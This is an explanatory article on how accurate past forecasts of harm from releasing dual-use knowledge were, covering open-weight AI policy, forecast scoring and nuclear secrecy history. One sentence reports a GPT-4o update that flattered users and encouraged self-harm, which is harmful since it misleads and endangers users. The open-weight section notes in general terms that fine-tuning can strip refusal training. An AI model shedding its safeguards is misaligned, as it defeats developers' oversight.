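# How accurate were past forecasts of harm from releasing dual-use knowledge?

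## Dual-use knowledge and the disputes over releasing it

Dual-use knowledge is information, methods or tools that can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a precise description of a flaw in a popular email program shows administrators what to repair and thieves where to break in, and its writer cannot control who acts first. Scientists, engineers, editors and officials have argued for more than eighty years over whether to publish such knowledge. Both sides made predictions, some about the bombs, epidemics or crime that publication would bring, and others about how secrecy would harm science and security. Many of those predictions are now old enough to check.

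Release means making knowledge or a tool available to anyone, in a way that no one can undo. A journal article counts, and so does a file on a public website once strangers have copied it, but a report that circulates among a dozen cleared colleagues does not.

Releases differ in how much work they leave to the recipient. An idea leaves nearly all of it. When physicists learned in 1939 that a splitting uranium nucleus emits extra neutrons, they could see that a chain reaction might be possible, but they still had years of engineering ahead of them. A method, such as a laboratory protocol, lays out the steps, but someone has to carry them out, often using tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and can't get from written instructions. A working tool, such as a program that scans computers for known flaws, has much of the skill built in. A trained AI model is harder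 to classify because its user can ask for help with tasks that its makers never had in mind, including writing a tool or explaining a method.

Publication is also seldom all or nothing. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) divide the decision into what to release, when, and to whom. They observe that most AI researchers and labs don't always publish a fully runnable system, often for practical or commercial reasons. They also list factors that make serious misuse of a capability more or less likely, such as whether it has the attention of malicious people, what skill and resources they would need, and whether the gain would justify the effort.

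### Open-weight models

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these weights and takes a great deal of computing. They determine how the model processes each part of its input and therefore what it produces. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. The term is narrower than "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that developers who publish weights often keep the training data and code to themselves, so outsiders can alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

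A closed model stays on its developer's computers. Customers use it over the internet, either through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The developer can watch for misuse, block a customer, correct a fault or withdraw the model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. If evaluators had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have posted a corrected file,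 but it could not reliably have stopped people from using and sharing the copies they already had.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, another leading developer, that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No government could have cut off everyone's access to a model that people had already downloaded.

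Downloading a model also gives the user control over its safeguards. The filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, so the user can leave them off. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training (fine-tuning) can undo this, and Özcan and colleagues note that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the refusals by accident. Licence terms help little. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users put Meta's open-weight models to military use, which the licence forbade.

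Evidence of harm is also harder to collect for downloaded models, because nobody has a central view of how people use them. A finding that no harm occurred is therefore weaker.

### The case for openness and the case for restriction

People who favour openness usually argue first that it helps defenders. Anyone who has to repair a system, prepare for a disease or audit a model needs to know what can go wrong, and secrecy withholds that knowledge from many defenders to keep it from a few attackers. They add that science advances when researchers can build on one another's work. Casper and colleagues, who are concerned mainly with the risks of open weights, accept this point, noting that independent researchers could do safety work on a system close to the frontier after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account affiliated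 with China's state broadcaster, makes a similar case for government. It argues that testing a top model takes far fewer chips than the tens of thousands needed to train one, so open weights let many more institutes and public agencies check a model's dangers for themselves.

Advocates of openness also argue that withholding gains little when the motive to develop something is strong enough, because another group will develop and publish it. Whittlestone and Ovadya describe a further fear, that restriction would give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other American companies raised a commercial version of this concern in July 2026, in an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reports that the companies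 believe such rules would undermine competition and drive more users to Chinese systems.

Advocates of restriction answer that attackers also learn from what is published. Their other main argument is that publication can't be undone, whereas a developer who holds something back this year can still publish it next year. Many of them prefer delay to permanent secrecy because delay gives defenders time to prepare. Computer security already works partly this way, with researchers telling a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public. Advocates of restriction also doubt that a lack of observed harm shows that release is safe. Özcan and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and that this "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety", since the models were improving so quickly.

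Many people support both open research and some limits on access. The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, states that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all", but it also endorses restricting public access when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety.

Whittlestone and Ovadya trace most of the disagreement to beliefs about how large the risks are on each side, whether restricting release would actually prevent misuse, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Some people value openness for its own sake, and past cases are unlikely to change their minds. For everyone else, these are largely questions of fact. The central question is how much harm would not have happened without the release, known as marginal harm. The claim that secrets leak anyway is also a forecast, and it is incomplete without an estimate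 of how long the secret will last, since three months may be enough time to repair a program but is far too little to develop a vaccine.

### The disputes

In each dispute below, people made forecasts that can be compared with later events. A few of the disputes were over publications that objectors hoped to stop or delay, and others were over tools already in circulation.

| Field | Year | Knowledge or tool | Who objected |
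|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1939 | Measurements of the neutrons that fission gives off | Leo Szilard, physicist |
| Nuclear | 1945 | The Smyth Report, the official US account of the atomic bomb project | James Chadwick, head of the British scientific mission, at first |
| Nuclear | 1979 | A magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works | US Department of Energy |
| Biology | 2002 | Laboratory synthesis of poliovirus | Dave Weldon and other members of the US Congress |
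| Biology | 2005 | Genome of the 1918 influenza virus | Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy, technologists |
| Biology | 2011–12 | Experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets | US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity |
| Biology | 2018 | Laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox | Gregory Koblentz and other biosecurity specialists |
| Cryptography | 1977 | Academic papers on public-key encryption | Joseph Meyer, an employee of the US National Security Agency |
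| Cryptography | 1991 | PGP, a free encryption program | US federal investigators |
| Cryptography | 2014 | Encryption by default on smartphones | James Comey, director of the FBI |
| Software | 1995 | SATAN, a free scanner for security flaws | Some system administrators and security specialists |
| Software | 2001 | Working instructions for exploiting software flaws | Scott Culp of Microsoft |
| Software | 2003 | Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins | Some security companies and practitioners |
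| AI | 2019 | GPT-2, a text generator | OpenAI, its own developer |
| AI | 2022 | Stable Diffusion, an image generator | Anna Eshoo, US representative |
| AI | 2023 | LLaMA, Meta's language model | Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, US senators |

GPT-2 is the odd case because the warning came from its developer. In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full model, citing "concerns about malicious applications". Some researchers backed the decision, but many prominent ones did not. Whittlestone and Ovadya give the example of Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype.

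The list over-represents famous disputes. Researchers publish a great deal of dual-use knowledge without public objection, and few forecasts about those releases are on record.

### Why the question matters in late 2026

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by 6 to 12 months, according to Casper and colleagues, who rely on estimates from 2024 and 2025. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. These figures are old for this field. But if the gap is still similar, the abilities that alarmed the Commerce Department in June 2026 could appear in a downloadable model in 2027, and no directive could then restrict them.

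President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), ten days before that directive. The order is mostly about cyberattacks. Agencies must set up a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. Their participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, compared the approach to existing controls on dual-use goods such as lasers and sensors. It warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow.

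The order does not mention open-weight models. According to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), the review framework that the White House showed to companies in August reportedly exempts open-weight models made by US companies, and the administration had no plans to publish the framework. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese news agency report on the same framework, mentions that exempt models might face review later if their abilities increase sharply. Oddly, the government asks to test models in advance when developers could still withdraw them after release, but not the exempt open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. A later review of those models could still inform defenders.

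US policymakers have focused more on where open-weight models come from. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses across the economy were already using Chinese models widely, that much of this use was hard to track, and that the United States had no competitive alternative at the price and performance buyers wanted. The administration has considered requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, to discourage reliance on them without imposing new restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Disclosure might reduce dependence on China, but it would not stop criminals from downloading the models. Requiring a license to publish weights would go further, but it would raise a constitutional problem because it is unclear whether weights count as speech, as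 Vagle (2026) points out in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

On 16 October 2026, China, the source of many leading open-weight models, proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained the reasons in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an official question-and-answer text. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code, which the ministry fears could reach non-state groups, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. It would also restrict exports of the largest models. Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) gives the threshold as 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities, and names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above that size.

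Under the draft, installing a restricted model on computers abroad would generally count as an export, but serving foreign customers through an API would not. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain, and new open-source releases would qualify for near-automatic licences. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and gone ahead with open releases within a week of the announcement.

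## How to score a warning or a reassurance

To score an old forecast, a scorer first writes down what the speaker predicted, then decides what would count as its coming true, then finds out what happened, and finally estimates how much of the harm would have happened anyway. The order matters because a scorer who starts from the outcome will tend to let it influence how they interpret the forecast, especially if the forecast is vague.

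### Recording the forecast

The scorer should record the speaker, the date, the predicted event, its size, the deadline and the speaker's confidence. People rarely supply all of these. An official who tells a hearing that a published method will help terrorists has named an event but no death toll, year or probability. The scorer should leave those entries blank, because filling them with plausible guesses would mean scoring the guesses instead of the official's forecast.

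The record should also include any condition attached to the forecast. Many warnings predict harm only if something is published, so if the editors cut the dangerous passage, the forecast should count neither for nor against the speaker. Scoring is harder when a warning leads police, laboratories or software makers to take precautions that prevent the harm. The outcome is then the same as after a false alarm, so the scorer has to look for the precautions.

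Claims that something "could" happen need separate treatment because they aren't wrong if it never happens. Counting only the ones that came true overstates the accuracy of warnings, and counting the rest as misses understates it. It's better to look for a firmer statement from the same speaker, such as a date, a number or a bet. Some "could" claims are about capability and can be checked directly. For example, a laboratory can test whether a novice could break into a certain computer with a certain tool, even if no criminal ever tries. The rest can't be scored, but the scorer should report how many there were, because a record built from the few precise forecasts may not represent the many vague ones. Reassurances of the form "there is no evidence that…" have the same defect, because they describe the present and no later harm can contradict them.

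Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wrote in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005) that "terrorists will use weapons of mass destruction if allowed the opportunity". An absence of attacks can't prove this warning wrong, because a defender can always reply that the terrorists never had the opportunity. But for the same report, Lugar also asked 85 experts for the probability of particular attacks within five and ten years, and anyone can score those answers against what happened.

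### Resolution criteria and outcomes

Resolution criteria are the conditions under which a forecast counts as having come true. They should be set in advance, but for historical forecasts this is usually impossible, so the scorer has to write them decades later. The best substitute is to write them from the speaker's words alone, before looking up what happened, or to have someone who doesn't know the outcome write them. If the words allow two reasonable readings, the scorer should score the forecast under both and see whether the difference matters.

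Lugar was a careful questioner, but his question on biology left open how many deaths would count. It asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities". It is unclear whether a repeat of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, would have counted. One expert might have given a percentage with five deaths in mind and another with five thousand.

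Some outcomes are easy to establish, such as whether a nuclear bomb has exploded in a city. Smaller harms are harder to establish because a company may hide a break-in or never notice it, and investigators may know that a crime happened without knowing which tool the criminal used. If a scorer finds no examples of such a harm, they can only write "no recorded cases" and note who was looking.

### Marginal harm

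Even if the predicted harm occurred, the release may have made no difference. To find the harm the release added, the scorer has to subtract the harm that would have occurred without it, which nobody can observe.

Suppose thieves use a newly published tool in 1,000 break-ins during its first year. If 600 of those would have happened anyway with older tools, and administrators used the same tool to prevent 150 others, the marginal harm is 1,000 − 600 − 150 = 250 break-ins. If a rival would have published something equivalent after six months, the release accounts only for the harm in the first six months. With different figures the result could be negative, meaning that the release prevented more harm than it caused. A scorer can look for evidence on each quantity, such as the trend before the release or how close other groups were to the same result, but the answer will usually be a range.

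*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to open-weight models and called it marginal risk. In its framework, an analyst first describes the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, and then the risk and defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to that risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and lists the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They concluded only that those six could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were flawed.

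"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add to what existing technology already poses, in two cases. It judges that risk low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open ones. It judges the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but users could now tune an open model to a particular person's appearance, and someone without skill could then use the result. There were already documented victims. A single verdict on "the risk of open models" would therefore have been wrong about at least one of these harms.

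The marginal risk of a release also depends on what it is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues allow several comparisons, including the world before the model and a world in which the developer offered it only through an API. If the API's safeguards are easy to get around, the second comparison gives a smaller marginal risk than one might expect. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits of release and can't cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

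Their finding on software flaws dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. An estimate like this needs a date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the same point about evaluations at release. People can later fine-tune a model in ways that weaken its protections, so a comparison made at release doesn't settle how much harm will follow. It also says that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools.

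### Errors in both directions

Warnings and reassurances both make claims about the harm from releasing knowledge and the drawbacks of restricting it, and each can overstate or understate either one. Scoring warnings only for exaggeration and reassurances only for complacency would therefore miss some errors.

| | Forecast too much | Forecast too little |
|---|---|---|
| People who want restriction | They predict attacks that never come | They miss the harm that does come, or the useful work that restriction prevents |
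| People who want openness | They predict that restriction will cripple a field, which then carries on | They predict no misuse, and criminals adopt the tool within weeks |

One person can make two of these errors at once. Someone might object to an image generator by warning about faked election videos, when most of the victims turn out to be women whose photographs strangers have turned into pornography. That warning overstated the harm to elections and understated the abuse, but scoring only whether harm occurred would count it as correct.

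Forecasts of the harm from restricting knowledge need the same care as forecasts of the harm from releasing it, because both depend on what would have happened under the other decision. If the release goes ahead, nobody finds out how much a delay would have slowed research, and if officials block it, nobody finds out how many attacks it would have caused. Part of every dispute therefore goes untested, and the scorer should leave that part blank.

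### The Brier score

Where a forecaster gave a probability, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. For one forecast it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who says 30% scores 0.09 if nothing happens and 0.49 if it does. Lower is better. For several forecasts, take the average. A person who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, which makes a convenient mark for knowing nothing.

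The square is there for a reason. Suppose a forecaster believes that the true chance is q but announces p. The score to expect is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by announcing what they believe. The second part comes from the unpredictability of the event itself and stays the same whatever the forecaster announces. Even a perfect forecaster should expect a score of 0.21 on an event with a 30% chance, so a single low or high score is very weak evidence about skill.

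### The Lugar survey

Lugar sent out 132 questionnaires in late 2004 and early 2005 and received 85 replies, from former defence secretaries, diplomats, weapons inspectors, scholars and others. Not all of them answered every question. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reviewed the survey for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and found that none of the attacks it asked about had occurred since. If we take that as the outcome, the scores for the ten-year forecasts are as follows.

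| Attack within ten years | Mean forecast | Median forecast | Brier score of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion in an attack | 29.2% | 20% | 0.085 |
| Major biological terrorist attack | 32.6% | 20% | 0.106 |
| Major chemical terrorist attack | 30.5% | 15% | 0.093 |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major portion of a city | 39.8% | 40% | 0.158 |

The average is about 0.11. Using the medians instead of the means lowers it to about 0.07, because a few very high answers pulled the means up. Neither figure is the score of a typical expert. Squaring penalises extreme answers heavily, so the experts' individual scores are worse on average than the score of their mean answer. For example, four people put the chance of a nuclear attack at 100%, and each scored 1, the worst possible result.

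Some of the answers may not have been real estimates. Booker and colleagues noticed a cluster of responses between 50% and 59%. On the ten-year dirty-bomb question, 21% of the answers fell in that range, against 6% in the range just below and 1% in the range just above. They suspect that many experts wrote 50%. That answer may mean "I have no idea", but the formula treats it like any other forecast.

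If the experts' probabilities had been exactly right, their expected score would have been about 0.22. They scored 0.11, which is better, because none of the attacks happened. Anyone who gave lower probabilities did better still. A forecaster who said 5% for each attack would have scored 0.0025, and one who said zero would have had a perfect score.

### How little the quiet decade proves

The gap between 0.11 and 0.0025 looks like a rout. A fairer way to compare the two forecasters is to ask how probable each of them made the thing that actually happened, which was four attacks failing to occur. If the four were independent, the experts' numbers gave that outcome a probability of

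0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.602 ≈ 0.20

and the 5% forecaster gave it

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

The outcome therefore favours the second forecaster by about four to one, which is only modest evidence. A reader who initially found the two equally credible should now be about 80% confident in the lower numbers, and one who initially trusted the experts four times as much should now be undecided.

Even four to one is probably too high, because the attacks were not independent. A terrorist group with the money and skill for one such weapon is likelier to manage another, and security measures against one may stop several. Lugar made this point in 2005 and suggested that the combined ten-year risk of some attack was as much as 70%. That leaves a 30% chance of no attack, which reduces the 5% forecaster's advantage to less than three to one if that forecaster's own figure for no attack stays at 81%. In the extreme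 case, the other attacks could happen only in a decade that also had a dirty bomb attack. The experts' chance of no attack would then be 60% and the 5% forecaster's would be 95%, a ratio of 1.6 to one.

Booker and colleagues are harsher. They call the experts' predictive ability poor and write that if the predictions had been good, the vast majority of experts should not have answered above 10%. This treats the absence of attacks as showing that the right probability was close to zero. But when they used Bayes' theorem to combine the experts' ten-year answers on nuclear attack with the fact that none had occurred, the average fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%, which supports a milder judgment.

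People who make such forecasts can misread them in the same way. Michael Krepon, who had answered the survey, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009) that, with one year of the five-year period left and no major attack so far, 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for the estimates to have validity. The estimates could be valid without any attack, because the median expert had put the five-year risk at 10% for a nuclear attack and 10% for a biological one. At those odds, the most likely result for each was no attack.

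There are other reasons to suspect that the estimates were too high. Lugar and his staff chose whom to ask, and Lugar wanted more done to stop these weapons spreading. None of the experts thought their own country spent too much on this, and nearly four-fifths thought it spent too little. Krepon quotes the political scientist Richard Betts's observation that the people interested in the question are "those inclined to be worried about it". This is a fair reason for doubt, though it would apply equally if an attack had happened. Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but of the 119 documents Booker and colleagues found citing it, only 14 explicitly criticised it.

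The survey has a more basic limit as evidence about releasing knowledge, because the experts forecast attacks from any cause. Nobody asked them whether a particular scientific paper, or openness in general, would make an attack more likely. If a terrorist group had spread smallpox in 2010, the experts would have scored better than the forecaster who said 5%, but that would not have shown that any publication had helped. The survey can indicate whether specialists in these weapons tend to give high numbers, and it provides a clear example of the arithmetic, but it contains no estimate of the marginal harm from releasing knowledge.

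### The forecast of new nuclear states

The same experts did clearly worse on a question that has attracted less attention, which was how many countries without a working nuclear weapon would acquire one. The median answers Lugar received were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, and no other country is known to have acquired a weapon by 2025, when the twenty years ended. Even the count of one is arguable, and a strict scorer might make it zero, because North Korea had announced in February 2005, while Lugar was still collecting answers, that it already had nuclear weapons.

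On the more generous count, the experts were off by one at five years, by three at ten and by five at twenty. Only three of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question expected fewer than two new nuclear states. The forecasts didn't include probabilities, so the Brier formula doesn't apply, but a rough calculation is possible. If new nuclear states had appeared independently at an average rate of six every twenty years, the chance of seeing one or none in twenty years would have been under 2%. The true process is less regular, because one country's bomb may prompt its neighbours to build their own, so long quiet periods are more likely than this calculation assumes. Still, this is much stronger evidence of an overclaim than the absence of attacks, because the experts expected several new nuclear states and at most one appeared.

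The experts also agreed with one another about nuclear spread. Lugar described their five- and ten-year answers as "extremely consistent", and 60 of 77 put the ten-year figure between two and five. Their answers about attacks ranged across almost the whole scale, yet the evidence that those answers were wrong is weak. In this case, agreement among experts did not indicate accuracy. Other forecasts of nuclear spread would help judge whether this group was unusual, but they belong with the history of nuclear secrecy.

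### When the outcome is in doubt

The scores above depend on the finding that no attack occurred, which is debatable for chemical weapons. In August 2013, sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States and many other governments blamed the Syrian army. Lugar had asked about "a major chemical weapons terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities". Ghouta was certainly major and killed many people, but most people would not call an attack by a government's army terrorism.

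In 2007, insurgents in Iraq set off a series of truck bombs loaded with chlorine. These were terrorist attacks by any ordinary definition, and they killed dozens of people and made hundreds ill. However, most of the deaths seem to have come from the explosions rather than the gas. Whether this was a major chemical attack with numerous fatalities depends on whether we count only the deaths caused by the gas.

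The natural reading of "terrorist" in the question probably excludes both, but a scorer could read the word differently and count one of them. The experts' squared error on chemical weapons would then rise from 0.09 to 0.48, and their average score across the four questions from 0.11 to 0.21. The forecaster who said 5% each time would average 0.23, slightly worse than the experts, so the ranking would reverse. The likelihood comparison would reverse too. If the four questions are treated as independent, the experts gave one chemical attack and no others a probability of about 9%, against 4% from the other forecaster, so the likelihood ratio is about two to one in the experts' favour.

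With so few events, scorers can't prevent a single ruling from changing the result. They can publish the results under both possible rulings and refuse to draw a firm conclusion from any result that one ruling would overturn.

### The Rees–Pinker bet

Better wording in advance would have prevented most of the trouble in scoring the chemical weapons forecasts. Even careful forecasters can word a prediction badly, as a well-known bet between two scientists shows. In 2002 Martin Rees, the UK's Astronomer Royal, began writing about the danger of a biological catastrophe. He offered a public bet that a single episode of "bioterror or bioerror", beginning by the end of 2020, would cause a million casualties within six months. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with effects like those of an attack. Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, took the other side in 2017, with $400 for charity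 at stake.

The forecast was excellent by the standards of this field because it specified an event, a size and a deadline. Pinker argued that pessimists gain a reputation for seriousness whether or not they are right. He also argued that an extreme kind of event that has never happened is unlikely to happen soon, and that few people want mass destruction and fewer still have the skill to engineer a virus. Rees replied that long runs of gradual improvement can end in one sudden loss, and that rare extreme events account for most of the risk.

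COVID-19 then far exceeded the bet's casualty threshold. Rees would win if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, but Pinker would win if the pandemic began when an animal infected a person, because the terms excluded natural outbreaks. The terms specified in some detail whose casualty figures to use, but they named nobody to decide the cause.

*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an essay the two men wrote together, describes what followed. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin for COVID-19, which would have meant that Pinker won. But both men thought a laboratory leak was possible and agreed to wait for clearer evidence. By June, more scientists were taking a leak seriously, and the two conceded that their bet "may never be settled".

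There is still no agreed answer. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's advisers reported that the weight of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports that they also called the question inconclusive until they received information they had requested but not been given. Most virologists who study the origins of pandemics find the evidence for an animal source very strong. Some US intelligence agencies lean towards a laboratory accident, with low to moderate confidence, and The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), a Trump administration web page, presents a leak as established. If the terms had referred only to "the official finding", the winner would depend on which official body's finding counted.

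Because of this gap, the bet did not give a clear result on a precise forecast, which was the main thing it could have provided. One more sentence in the terms might have prevented this. For example, Rees and Pinker could have agreed that Rees would win only if a named scientific body had concluded by the end of 2025 that the event began with an attack or an accident, and that Pinker would win otherwise. Such a rule could give the wrong answer, but both men would have known the risk when they signed. The bet still would not have measured the harm from publishing research, because a laboratory can have an accident whether or not it publishes anything.

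Others who disagreed about the origin of COVID-19 did find a way to settle their bet. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur who favoured the lab-leak theory, and Peter Miller, a programmer who didn't, each staked $100,000 on a debate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, they agreed beforehand on two judges with relevant scientific training and paid each $5,000. The judges could then decide the bet even if the evidence never became conclusive.

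Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* (August 2026) describes a different bet, made by the blog's writer. The writer bet that two more years of evidence would not move superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, from favouring a natural origin to favouring a leak. A new poll found their views almost unchanged, and the writer won $250,000. The bet was easy to settle because it concerned opinions about the origin, which a poll can measure. The writer admitted betting at least as much on the expectation that decisive evidence rarely turns up four to six years after an event, and that people rarely change their minds without it.

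## Nuclear secrets: forecasts and outcomes

The dispute over nuclear secrecy is the oldest on the list, and its forecasts are the easiest to compare with outcomes. Nuclear tests are hard to hide, so we usually know which countries have the bomb, and the US government has declassified many of its analysts' secret forecasts. It is much harder to establish what any one publication contributed, because countries that build a bomb seldom explain where they learned how.

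### Szilard's campaign for secrecy, 1939–40

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, heard in January 1939 that uranium nuclei could split. He had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933 and saw that if each split released more than one neutron, a bomb might be possible. He wanted physicists in the democracies to share such results privately and keep them out of the journals, so that Germany could not use them. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructed this campaign for secrecy from letters and interviews.

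Most of the physicists Szilard approached disagreed with him about the danger, secrecy, or both. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had concluded that an explosive chain reaction would never happen, and answered "Nuts!" Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion and thought that military experts would learn anything important despite secrecy. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot's team expected industrial reactors long before bombs. They also doubted that papers circulating privately in four countries would stay out of Germany, and they feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke the secrecy pact.

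In March 1939 the Columbia physicists and Joliot's team independently detected the neutrons. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay the Columbia papers, and leading British physicists offered their support. Joliot's team published, partly because they mistakenly thought the discovery was already public. A press release had credited it to a group in Washington, but that group had found a different and harmless effect. On 22 April the French team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and Szilard's plan collapsed. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Three German scientists wrote to their government about it, a British physicist warned his, and official research began in both countries.

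Szilard had more success in keeping fission research unpublished in 1940, after the war had begun. He held back his own paper on how a reactor might work. He also asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it useful for reactors. Fermi lost his temper, but complied when a senior colleague asked. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper that pointed to the material later called plutonium. A related paper from Berkeley was still published in June, and protests about it helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee that screened all American papers on fission. The physicists did this without government help.

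The carbon measurement is the best evidence that secrecy slowed Germany. German physicists made their own measurement later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. Their project then relied on heavy water, which it never got enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Publication probably would have exposed the German error, but it is much less likely to have led to a German bomb. Some historians have since argued that German officials learned of the error and still judged sufficiently pure carbon too expensive. Germany also spent far less money and labour on its project than the United States did.

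Stopping publication can also reveal a secret. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had vanished from foreign journals. He inferred that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts. He was right, but Stalin's spies had probably already supplied the same news in more detail. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports that arrived after June 1941. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had also urged military work on atomic energy more than a year before Flerov wrote, based on papers that had mostly appeared abroad.

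Szilard was right that a bomb was possible. Fermi had been far too doubtful, and he ran the first reactor himself in December 1942. Szilard was also right that publication would prompt German officials to act, but Germany never built a bomb. French silence might have gained only months, since two groups had found the neutrons released by fission in the same month and German chemists had discovered fission itself. The forecast that secrecy could not work was too strong. About fifteen months after the French refused to keep quiet, a few physicists imposed secrecy by letter and kept the carbon measurement out of Germany.

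### The gas centrifuge

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of the rare form that can fuel a bomb. Centrifuge plants need far less electricity than the enrichment plants of the 1940s and fit into ordinary buildings, so they are easier to hide. In February 1960 analysts at Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, concluded that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant that could supply a few weapons. They estimated how long different kinds of country would need and revised the figures in 1964. Both sets of estimates appear in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

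| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of US work | 1964, with knowledge of US work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (West Germany, Sweden) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate (Israel, Brazil) | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial (Cuba, Egypt) | 8 years, with foreign help | Not possible | 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

The 1964 figures are unusually useful because they include a forecast of marginal harm. The analysts expected leaked knowledge to save an industrial country three years and an intermediate country two years. They thought help from abroad would determine whether a non-industrial country succeeded at all.

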